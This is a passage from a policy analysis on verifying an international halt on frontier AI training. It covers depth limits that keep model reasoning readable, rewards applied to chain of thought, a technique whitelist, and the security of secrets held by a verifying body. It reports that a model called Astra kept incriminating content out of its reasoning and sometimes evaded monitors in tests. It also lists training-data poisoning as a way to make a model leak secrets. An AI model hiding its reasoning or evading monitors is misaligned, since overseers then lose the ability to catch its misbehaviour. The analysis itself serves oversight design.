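with both logarithms rounded up. The 70-billion-parameter model from the attention example has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At a context length of 131,072 tokens, its depth is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Running all the layers twice would raise this to nearly 14,000. If the model instead passed its internal numbers from one token to the next for 1,000 steps, the depth would be almost 7 million.

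According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A regulator therefore has plenty of room to set a depth limit that allows ordinary models and excludes those that reason mostly in internal numbers. Looped models are harder to classify because they can fall anywhere between the two groups.

The regulator can calculate the depth before training starts. It needs the number of layers, the width, the context length, the maximum number of loops, and a statement of whether any internal state passes from step to step without becoming text. Most of this information falls under a level 3 declaration, and the calculation requires no training code.

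The limit would need a precise definition. One proposed test of whether a model relies mainly on text allows up to 100,000 steps in a row without readable words. Its author counts about 400 steps for a single pass through GPT-3, so the test would allow 250 passes. Redwood Research's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000 per pass, so the same limit would allow only 12. Redwood Research also says its measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent open model, a misleadingly high score. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks a limit on depth would have to be very low to provide much safety.

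### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Training that rewards the wrong thing can make a model's reasoning unreadable even if its architecture is ordinary. Redwood Research's measure of depth can't detect this, because depth depends on what the architecture allows, regardless of what the model learned to write.

Developers sometimes reward a model's written reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter, more polite or more logical. Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning may then become a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Rewarding only the final answer may still change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence their scores. Even using the reasoning to find and fix faults in training tasks could affect it over several runs, since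 the developer would tend to keep the models whose reasoning showed no obvious problems.

A complete ban on rewarding a model's reasoning could also do harm. Korbak and colleagues think such training might make some models reason more safely, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable text for much better behaviour. They recommend that developers weigh these choices and explain in the model's published documentation why they went ahead with a design whose reasoning people can't monitor. Under a halt, developers could give the verifying body the same explanation before the training run.

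Even an honest developer can declare its training methods incorrectly. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a mistake at OpenAI, where automated graders that helped set the rewards accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. If OpenAI had declared before training that its graders would see only the answers, the declaration would have been false even though OpenAI believed it. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

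#### Measuring the result

A regulator could test whether a model's reasoning is readable instead of asking how the developer trained it. OpenAI has released datasets and code for such tests so that other developers can report comparable results. The tests measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, especially its misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows why both kinds of information are useful. It states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on their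 written reasoning.

The tests detected the decline but didn't show what caused it. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper architecture being an important cause. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons he said did not depend on changes in architecture. A regulator that knew the depth of Astra and its predecessor, and what each training run rewarded, could better judge which explanation was right. That matters for the next run because limiting depth wouldn't help if the rewards were responsible.

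Like tests of capability, these tests come too late to prevent a run. But if they showed during training that the model's reasoning was becoming less readable, the verifying body could require the developer to return to an earlier copy of the model. OpenAI's tests suggest that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is also easier to monitor, though it costs more to use. As another condition for exempted runs, the verifying body could therefore require the smaller model where both would serve the stated purpose.

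### The technique whitelist

Rules about readable reasoning forbid particular methods, while MIRI's draft treaty has a whitelist of approved methods and forbids all others. The draft defines methods broadly to include architectures, ways to adjust the parameters, ways to split text into tokens, the selection and generation of data, ways to divide the work among chips, and training algorithms. It excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts.

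The whitelist would also help enforce the draft's ban on research into more efficient training. Such research is hard to detect because it can involve just a few people and ordinary computers, but anyone who wants to benefit from a discovery has to use it in a training run. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in an approved run as evidence of forbidden research, without needing to forecast what the method would achieve.

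An unlisted method is not always new, however. Researchers would have published many techniques before any treaty, and the list would omit some of them. A developer that used one of these would break the rule without having done any research. To tell old methods from new ones, inspectors would need an archive of the methods that were public when the treaty took effect. Even a method missing from the archive should only prompt an investigation, since two engineers can have the same idea independently.

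The draft doesn't specify how detailed each entry on the whitelist should be, and the answer decides how well it copes with harder cases.

#### A new combination of listed methods

A looped transformer has the same layers as an ordinary one, but they are connected differently, which changes how the model reasons. An inspector who checked the parts against the list would find nothing wrong. The verifying body can't approve every combination in advance, because 20 techniques can be combined in more than a million ways.

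A regulator could list complete recipes. Each entry would name an architecture, its training methods, a range of sizes and any parts a developer may swap. Anything else would need a review. This would slow down honest developers, but most exempted runs should be able to use a familiar recipe. A developer that says a medical model needs a new training method should have to explain why.

#### A known method with unusual settings

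The same technique can have very different consequences for monitoring depending on its setting, as with two loops versus 64, or a small versus a very large penalty on long reasoning. Each whitelist entry therefore needs a range of permitted settings as well as a name.

A developer may also be able to increase the number of loops after training. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it would fall outside the draft's definition of a method and the whitelist wouldn't apply. The verifying body could limit the number of loops in use as well as in training, and test the finished model above that limit to find out how much a developer would gain by exceeding it.

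#### A change during the run

The draft sensibly allows small, pre-approved modifications, since engineers often have to adjust a run that goes wrong. But a small change to the code can have a large effect on the model. Letting a grader read the chain of thought, for example, might mean changing only a line or two.

The verifying body should classify changes by what they affect. It could approve restarts and minor adjustments to the learning rate in advance. A new number format or a longer context changes the compute count, so the developer should report it before continuing. A change to the architecture, the teacher model or what the graders see could break a rule about methods, so it should need fresh approval. A developer that discovers an accidental change should also have to report it, and the penalty should be lighter if it reports promptly than if it stays silent.

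#### A method found by an AI system

If a developer asks an approved AI model to speed up its training program, the model might introduce an algorithm that nobody on the staff recognises as new. Inspectors could still find the algorithm, because the whitelist applies to the code regardless of who wrote it. But its presence would no longer be good evidence that researchers had deliberately broken the ban.

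The draft requires states to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, and a developer could use one to report a discovery made by its AI system. A state could abuse the channel by claiming that an AI system found something the state's researchers had developed in secret. The verifying body would have to ask for records of what people asked the system to do and how much computation it used. If the system had spent months testing new algorithms, the discovery was not accidental.

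Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing AI research by themselves. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a treaty should explicitly cover models that can do this.

The whitelist would also be slow to correct. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds and the boundaries of forbidden research, but the draft doesn't mention a similar power over the whitelist. The verifying body could pause a whole class of training runs, but it would be simpler to let it suspend a whitelist entry.

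### How exact a description has to be

After the reports about Astra, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for an industry standard on readable reasoning with "thoughtful technical specifications". Redwood Research's proposal shows how much work that would take. A developer could truthfully write that its model "reasons in natural language" even if the model passed internal numbers from step to step alongside the text. To exclude such cases, the proposal requires that the model first learn to produce human-readable material, that its reasoning use only symbols whose meaning comes from that stage, and that the developer not train it to use those symbols as a code for something else.

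The level of detail should follow from the rule that the regulator wants to enforce.

| Rule | Too vague | Specific enough to compare with the rule | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long reasoning in internal numbers | "A transformer" | Layers, width, context length, maximum loops, and any internal state passed between steps | The configuration and the part of the program that runs the model |
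| No rewards for the written reasoning | "Reinforcement learning on maths and coding" | Everything that each grader receives, and any penalty for length or style | The code that sets the rewards, and samples of what the graders received |
| No unapproved teacher models | "Some synthetic data" | The name of each teacher, the amount of text it produced, and whether this included its reasoning | Records of where the data came from |
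| Only whitelisted techniques | A list of familiar names | The recipe, with the value of every setting that has a limit | All the training code |

A written description is enough to show that an honest plan complies with a rule, and it gives inspectors something specific to check the run against. It works best for rules that depend on a few numbers, such as a limit on depth, and less well for rules about which information reaches which program, because the staff who write the description may get this wrong. OpenAI's engineers accidentally let the graders see the reasoning, even though they had the code. Inspectors reading the same code could miss the same mistake, so they should also read samples of the text the graders received during the run.

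These checks involve only parts of the program. Checking against the whitelist is different because an unapproved technique could be anywhere in the code, and a developer who wanted to hide it or didn't know it was there would leave it out of a written description. A treaty that includes a whitelist therefore has to give inspectors access to all the training code.

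## What an algorithmic secret is and what its loss would do

A whitelist would let inspectors see training code, which contains both the methods a developer worked hardest to find and much that every developer already knows. The harm from a leak depends on what a thief gets, whether the thief has the chips to use it, and how soon rivals would have learned it anyway.

### Secrets, weights and ordinary facts

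*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner hasn't published. The definition covers the idea and the working implementation. It excludes chips, raw data and finished models. It also excludes public knowledge of machine learning, unless a company has built that knowledge into a private implementation.

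The study's appendix takes its examples from published research, so it shows what kinds of thing can be secret but not what companies are hiding now. The pre-training examples include the transformer, the mixture-of-experts design, better rules for adjusting parameters, scaling laws, methods of filtering data, and ways to save memory by recalculating results instead of storing them. The post-training examples include learning from human preferences, training a small add-on while the main model stays fixed, and training a second model to check the first one's solutions. Other examples make finished models cheaper to run, for instance by reorganising attention so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory.

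Someone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model at once without doing any research. A stolen method, by contrast, is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the technique before publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

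Ordinary configuration facts, such as a parameter count, describe one product and don't usually explain how to make a better one.

### Why secrets are hard to keep

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a company can keep files that size on a few guarded servers. But a method may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code doesn't prevent leaks from the other two.

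Ten experts attended the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed remotely. They rated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker and how well various defences would work. The team also interviewed eight experts at greater length, searched the literature, and compared the two sets of ratings to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict. Most participants were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so the results are better evidence of how thieves could get in than of which methods are worth stealing. The team did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft.

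The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. It takes 38 of them from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights and adds six that matter mainly for ideas:

- drawing information out of staff in apparently innocent conversation;
- learning it from former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
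- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to somewhere less secure.

Surveillance of this kind is adequate for stealing an idea, though it would be impractical for stealing a terabyte of data. Researchers have even recovered speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet vibrating from the sound.

The experts worried most about people, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details are secret. Some attacks seemed feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems. A company's own AI tools are a newer risk, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might suggest a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

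### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. These are separate from the five levels of declaration.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic login security, encryption, monitoring of important devices | Very small |
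| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the information, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codenames, staff screening and monitoring, no personal devices | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, isolated networks, shielded rooms, two-person approval, travel rules | A different way of working |
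| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Security takes priority over keeping work going |

The study illustrates the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. With no special protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the recipe's owners send her a summary of what she needs. At level 3, they send it through a monitored channel, and an unusual pattern of requests raises an alarm. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary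 reaches her on a physical storage device under a two-person rule.

Many companies could reach the first two levels quickly and probably already have. The top two may need years of preparation and government help. Experts largely agreed on how much these would disrupt research but not on whether the protection was worth it. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

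### Which declarations give secrets away

A parameter count alone helps a rival very little, because it doesn't reveal the data, the number of training tokens or the training method. DeepSeek's two models of identical size showed how much a change of method can matter. Total compute is also of little help, though it gives rivals an idea of the developer's spending.

Numbers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Chinchilla rebalancing, which accounted for much of the historical gain in efficiency, is a rule about how many tokens to use to train a model of a given size. Before the rule was published, a list of one developer's recent models with their parameter and token counts could have revealed it. A regulator's collection of declarations can therefore be more sensitive than any single declaration.

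Coarse architecture (level 2 of the declaration scale) is usually safe to reveal because so many models share the same basic design, but a surprising entry can help rivals. If a leading developer declares a looped transformer, a rival learns that the developer thought the idea worth a very expensive training run, and can start its own experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once they knew it was possible. Revealing the full configuration (level 3) also saves a rival some trial and error, but for a familiar design, rivals can already get most of that knowledge from open models.

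At level 4, a description becomes a recipe when a competent engineer could use it to get the improvement without repeating the search that led to it. "Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems" doesn't meet that test, but it might if the developer added how it selects the problems, calculates the reward and sets the important numbers. Length is a poor guide, since a few sentences can hold a major insight while another method may need tens of thousands of lines of code. The EU's form recommends 400 words on the training process, which is more than enough to reveal a secret if the developer writes candidly.

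Explaining a design choice can reveal more than describing it. In their analysis of the workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight. A developer that explains why it rejected alternatives saves its rivals from testing them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to record the reasons for their key design choices.

Training code, at level 5, contains every setting and trick, including those nobody thought to mention. Including it adds most to the harm from a leak when the secret is a complicated piece of engineering. If the secret is one simple idea, a candid level 4 account would already have revealed it.

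### A method that cuts compute fivefold

Suppose training a leading model with public methods takes 90 days on 10,000 chips, and one developer has a secret method that needs only a fifth of the compute. A rival that steals the method can train an equally capable model in 90 days with 2,000 chips. If the rival already has 10,000 chips, it can train as if it had 50,000 chips and only public methods.

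Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide a way to translate this into test scores. They examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on a broad test called MMLU-Pro. Ten times more compute raised the natural logarithm of a model's odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A fivefold gain is therefore worth

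0.79 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.55,

which would take a model from 50% to about 63%.

The same work suggests that fivefold differences between companies are realistic. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. But these figures combine everything a company does differently, including its data and its use of teacher models, so they don't show that any single method is worth that much. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so a thief who obtained one successful recipe might not be able to repeat its success.

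At the frontier, secrets mattered much less than compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the top model at the start of their data and the one at the end. A small company that stole a method for training with a fifth of the compute would still be far behind. Secrets mattered more for small models. The compute major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and the team considers companies' own techniques and shared progress equally important in such gains.

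### Why a leak would do more harm during a halt

A halt would make secrets more valuable. If every developer must stay below the same compute limit, nobody can lawfully get ahead by buying more chips, so better methods become the main way to gain an advantage. Developers would also be training smaller models, where Mertens and colleagues found that proprietary methods matter most.

The same leak would make cheating easier. The draft treaty allows 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and these would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. With a method five times as efficient, they could get the same result from 2 × 10²³ FLOP, in about five months. A state with 5,000 hidden chips could use them as if it had 25,000. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a halt and that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for inspectors.

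Because a stolen recipe is already proven, a secret project using it would also need fewer researchers who can advance the frontier. Barnett notes that such researchers are relatively rare, so other states might notice if a government recruited many of them.

The fivefold figure might not apply to a small hidden run, because some methods save less at small scale. But a cap gives honest developers a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and someone secretly exceeding the cap would want those same methods.

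If the verifying body knew about the leak, it could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This would restore the intended limit on capability for anyone who used the stolen method, but it would burden honest developers who didn't have it and do nothing about chips that inspectors hadn't found. If the theft went unnoticed, the body would keep enforcing a limit that was five times too high. The theft would therefore harm every state that relies on the halt, as well as the developer, so they all have an interest in keeping the method secret.

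### How quickly rivals catch up

The strongest reason to worry less about leaks is that secrets rarely last long. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Researchers also gossip and change jobs, and anyone who downloads an open model can study its architecture.

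Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* similarly argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce", since open models aren't far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its combined capability score, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer in some areas, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

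These figures measure when rivals reach a similar score, not when they learn a method. Open developers often have fewer chips, so they may know a method for some time before they can match the model that first used it. They may also match a model by training on its answers, without learning how its developer made it. Epoch AI cautions that models trained this way may do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. Some secrets leave little trace in a finished model. Redwood Research notes that even developers of open models keep some things private, such as the mixture of data they train on.

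Copying doesn't necessarily let weaker companies catch up, either. Epoch AI points out that large companies can copy small ones too, and that a company with a tenth of the compute stays well behind if both adopt the same method. Using a copied method also takes time, because a new training run may last three months.

Still, in an ordinary commercial race most secrets seem to be worth months, not years, so a year-old description of a training run would usually be of little use to a rival. During a halt, the same record could stay valuable for much longer. Independent rediscovery depends on many people looking for the same improvement, and the draft treaty would forbid much of that research. There would also be fewer new models to study and fewer companies for researchers to move between. The evidence that secrets are short-lived comes from an industry where they can spread in all these ways.

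### Accusations of theft and copying

In February 2025, the US Justice Department announced a new indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plan to steal AI technology. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues summarise the case, he worked for a major American technology company, uploaded proprietary technical information, and left to start his own company. They cite it as an example of the risk from former employees. The case fits the experts' view that people with legitimate access are the greatest danger, but an indictment is an accusation and doesn't show whether anyone used the information to train a better model. The Justice Department has also accused the Chinese company Huawei of using ordinary business relationships to obtain trade secrets.

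Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of a different kind of copying called distillation, in which they trained their models on answers from its model Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude, while developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of abilities, and by more for narrow skills.

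If that is right, a rival could get a saving comparable to the fivefold example without stealing any method. This weakens the claim that a leaked declaration would be uniquely damaging. But distillation needs access to a stronger model, and a company can withhold its best models or limit who uses them. A distilled model also tends to approach its teacher's performance, while a stolen training method might help a rival overtake the company that invented it.

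### The case for publishing methods

Some developers avoid the problem of leaks by publishing. If a method is already public, a regulator's copy of it isn't worth stealing. Outside researchers can also look for dangers that the developer missed, such as a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and smaller companies and universities can build on the work. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that open models would benefit from wider scrutiny and that outside developers would help improve Meta's models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some insights are better shared, but take no position on which ones.

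The reply is that publication also helps people who want to do harm. The most concerning methods are cheap ones that improve an existing model, because a small group can apply them to an open model without paying for a large training run. Open models already have considerable capabilities. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This is evidence about releasing a model, and it supports the case against publishing methods only to the extent that those methods let others build or improve such a model.

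The balance therefore depends on the method. A technique that improves medical reasoning carries different risks from one that helps non-experts make weapons, and a general improvement in training efficiency could contribute to both. Ordinarily, publishing a general improvement may do little more than give rivals a method they would have discovered within months.

During a halt, publishing a fivefold saving in compute would help every hidden project at once, as much as a leak would help the projects it reached. But the verifying body would know to lower its limits, whereas after a successful theft only the thief might know that they needed lowering.

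## The verifying body as a holder of secrets

The main argument against detailed declarations is that they would put many developers' secrets in one place. It runs as follows:

1. Every copy of a secret gives thieves another place to steal it.
2. The body would hold the methods of every developer that trains under an exemption.
3. The body's members may be rivals of the states whose developers they inspect.
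4. A single breach could therefore expose every developer's methods at once, possibly to a rival.

### What concentration does to the odds

A calculation with invented numbers makes the argument easier to judge. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of leaking their methods in a given year, and a body that holds all five sets of methods has a 5% chance. Assume that the leaks are independent and that a leak from the body exposes everything it holds. A developer's methods then stay secret for the year only if neither the developer nor the body leaks, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Without the body, the expected number of sets lost in a year is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50. With the body, it is

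5 × (1 − 0.855) ≈ 0.73.

The chance of losing all five sets in one year is 0.1⁵ without the body, or 1 in 100,000. With the body, it is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05, or about 1 in 20.

| Invented example | Without the body | With the body |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sets lost in a year | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Chance that at least one set leaks in a year | 41% | 44% |
| Chance that a particular developer's set leaks in a year | 10% | 14.5% |
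| Chance that all five sets leak in the same year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that all five sets have leaked after ten years | 12% | 47% |

How much this matters depends on what a thief wants. If one developer is well ahead of the others, a thief mainly wants that developer's methods, and the verifying body raises the chance that they are stolen from 10% to 14.5%. All five developers' methods are worth more to a thief who can combine one developer's data filtering with another's reinforcement learning. But rivals often find the same methods, so the fifth set would usually add less than the first.

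The figure of 1 in 100,000 also depends heavily on leaks at different developers being independent. Developers rent computers from the same cloud companies, use much of the same software and hire each other's staff. If there were also a 1% chance each year of one attack reaching all five, the chance of a total loss without the body would already be about 1 in 100. Adding the body would then make a total loss about six times as likely, rather than 5,000 times. Separate leaks also add up over a long halt, as the last row of the table shows.

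The body could reduce the danger by holding fewer files as well as by guarding them better. Suppose it deleted each developer's files when a run ended and held only one set at a time. With the same 5% chance of a leak, it would add 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 sets to the expected yearly loss, compared with 0.225 if it kept all five. A body that kept all five would have to cut its chance of a leak to 1% to do as well. However, inspectors would still remember what they had seen after the files were deleted.

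### When openness costs security

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off that affects many arms-control agreements. States must reveal enough for others to check their compliance, but what they reveal can make them less secure. An inspector who visits a military base to count warheads may also learn about the base's weaknesses.

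The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information comes with it, and how much other states can already find out for themselves. There might be no trade-off if inspectors could confirm compliance without learning anything else, and there would be none if foreign spies already knew everything an inspection might reveal.

Total training compute is suitable to declare by these standards, because the number isn't very sensitive and reveals little that is irrelevant to a compute limit. Training code is poorly suited because it is highly sensitive and most of it has no bearing on whether a run is too large, although more of it would be relevant if the rules included a whitelist of techniques. Spies are also unlikely to know all of the code already. Harack and colleagues think states can observe the broad shape of each other's investments in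 chips and power, but can't reliably learn in detail what the chips compute.

Harack and colleagues expect that a year or more of serious preparation would produce workable compromises for most of the agreements they study. They concentrate on state secrets, reasoning that safeguards good enough for armies and intelligence agencies would probably protect companies too. That may be too optimistic, because armies mainly fear foreign states, while companies also fear competitors in their own country, which might hire a former inspector. Baker and colleagues say verification should protect both corporate and state secrets.

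### Inspectorates that collect as little as possible

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of holding sensitive technical files. It checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and monitors more than 700 declared facilities. States give it design information for each one, including the general layout, the equipment that handles nuclear material, and the procedures for tracking that material.

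The IAEA's model agreement of 1972, INFCIRC/153, allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs to safeguard nuclear material. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine it on the state's premises, so the agency doesn't have to receive a copy. The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, with narrow exceptions for its governing board and for staff who need the information. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

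The closest nuclear equivalent to a training method is the design of a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. Centrifuges have legitimate civilian uses, but their design is a valuable commercial secret and would help a state build a bomb. In the early 1980s, six countries and the inspectorates agreed that inspectors would enter centrifuge halls only a limited number of times a year, at short notice. They could check whether a plant was enriching uranium beyond its declared level without studying how the centrifuges worked.

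No large theft of design information from the IAEA appears to be publicly known. The best-known theft of centrifuge designs happened outside the agency in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, an employee of a Dutch contractor to the enrichment company Urenco, took designs that Pakistan later used in its weapons programme. In 2012, the IAEA confirmed that hackers had taken experts' contact details from an old server. The absence of a known large theft is encouraging for a verifying body, but it is weak evidence, because a competent intelligence service would keep such a theft quiet.

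The IAEA has an easier job than a body that enforces a technique whitelist. Its inspectors can weigh and sample uranium without understanding the machine that processed it, while whitelist inspectors have to examine the methods themselves. A stolen centrifuge design also takes years of difficult manufacturing to put into practice, but a rival that already has chips and engineers could use a stolen training method in its next run.

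The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar protections. Its Confidentiality Annex requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, to collect only the information it needs and to limit access to staff who need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. If somebody breaks the rules, the Director-General investigates and can lift the employee's immunity from prosecution. Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses a secret can't expect compensation from it.

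OPCW member states routinely receive each other's declarations, so the convention is a partial precedent for rivals sharing AI declarations. The sharing works because the declarations contain little about how a factory makes its products. For many civilian chemicals, a plant reports its output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes a year. This is much closer to the EU's parameter ranges than to training code.

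### Break-ins from outside

Good rules didn't stop a member state from trying to hack the OPCW. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, parked next to the organisation's headquarters in The Hague with equipment in the car boot for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch military intelligence caught the officers and expelled them. The Dutch government announced the case in October, and Russia denied the accusation.

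The GRU was probably more interested in the OPCW's investigations than in industrial secrets. The OPCW was then analysing the nerve agent used in an attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and investigating an attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Even so, the case supports the premise that a body's members may be its adversaries. Russia already received other members' declarations lawfully, yet it apparently still wanted information the OPCW did not share. Besides wanting to anticipate investigations, a hostile member would have a second motive to spy on a body that held training methods, because the files themselves would be valuable.

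In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which listed companies send financial reports to the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). EDGAR holds some reports briefly before publication. The hackers exploited a flaw in the part of the system that companies use for test filings, some of which contained genuine unpublished results. In 2019, the SEC accused a group of traders of using the stolen information to trade ahead of 157 earnings announcements, for a profit of at least $4.1 million.

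This attack comes closest to confirming the concentration argument. Hackers who entered one system got secrets from many companies, whose own security could not have prevented it. The SEC also didn't need some of the stolen information, because test filings don't have to contain real results. A regulator that accepts more information than it needs may leak information it had no use for.

Unpublished earnings are worth stealing only until the company announces them, while a training method can be useful for months, or longer during a halt in AI development. Traders leave records when they profit from stolen information. Even so, the SEC, which found the flaw in its filing system in 2016, learned only in August 2017 that somebody might have traded on what was stolen. A state that used a stolen method in a hidden data centre might never leave comparable evidence.

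### Inspectors with two employers

The United Nations inspections of Iraq in the 1990s show what can happen when inspectors also serve their own governments. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and long-range missiles. It depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, mainly because the UN had none of its own. Inspectors used radio scanners to listen to Iraqi communications and learn how Iraq was hiding evidence.

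In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's teams to spy on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. By then, the inspections had ended and the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq, including sites belonging to the forces that protected Saddam Hussein.

Fear of espionage affected the inspections long before these reports. According to historical research cited by Harack and colleagues, Saddam kept obstructing the inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services worked and so help foreign powers attack him. His obstruction looked like proof that he was hiding weapons. An AI developer or state could likewise refuse access to its code to protect a method, and inspectors would struggle to tell this from an attempt to hide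 a forbidden run.

When the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it required the new commission's staff to be UN employees who answered only to the UN. This rule reduces the problem of divided loyalty, although it can't prevent a government from secretly recruiting an inspector.

Unlike the main AI powers, Iraq had lost a war and had to accept inspections by its enemies without inspecting them in return. If the United States and China inspected each other, each could retaliate for espionage by withdrawing access, which would give both some reason not to spy. Countries without large AI industries wouldn't have the same leverage.

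### The biological weapons protocol

Fear of losing trade secrets can prevent a verification agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification system. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and to accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

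American drug companies had opposed routine visits to their plants. A skilled visitor might learn something from the strains of microbe a company uses or how it grows them. By contrast, American chemical manufacturers had helped shape the chemical treaty's inspection rules and supported ratification. They could show inspectors that a plant wasn't making weapons and still reveal little about their products.

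Of these cases, the failed protocol most closely resembles a treaty that regulates training methods. Harack and colleagues point out that the line between offensive and defensive biology is thin, so inspectors would have had to study ordinary civilian work in detail. Machine learning research poses the same difficulty, and small teams in either field can do important work without much visible equipment.

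A treaty that limits only compute can rely on counting chips, as the nuclear and chemical treaties partly rely on counting equipment. The more a treaty regulates methods, the more it will have the problems of the biological protocol.

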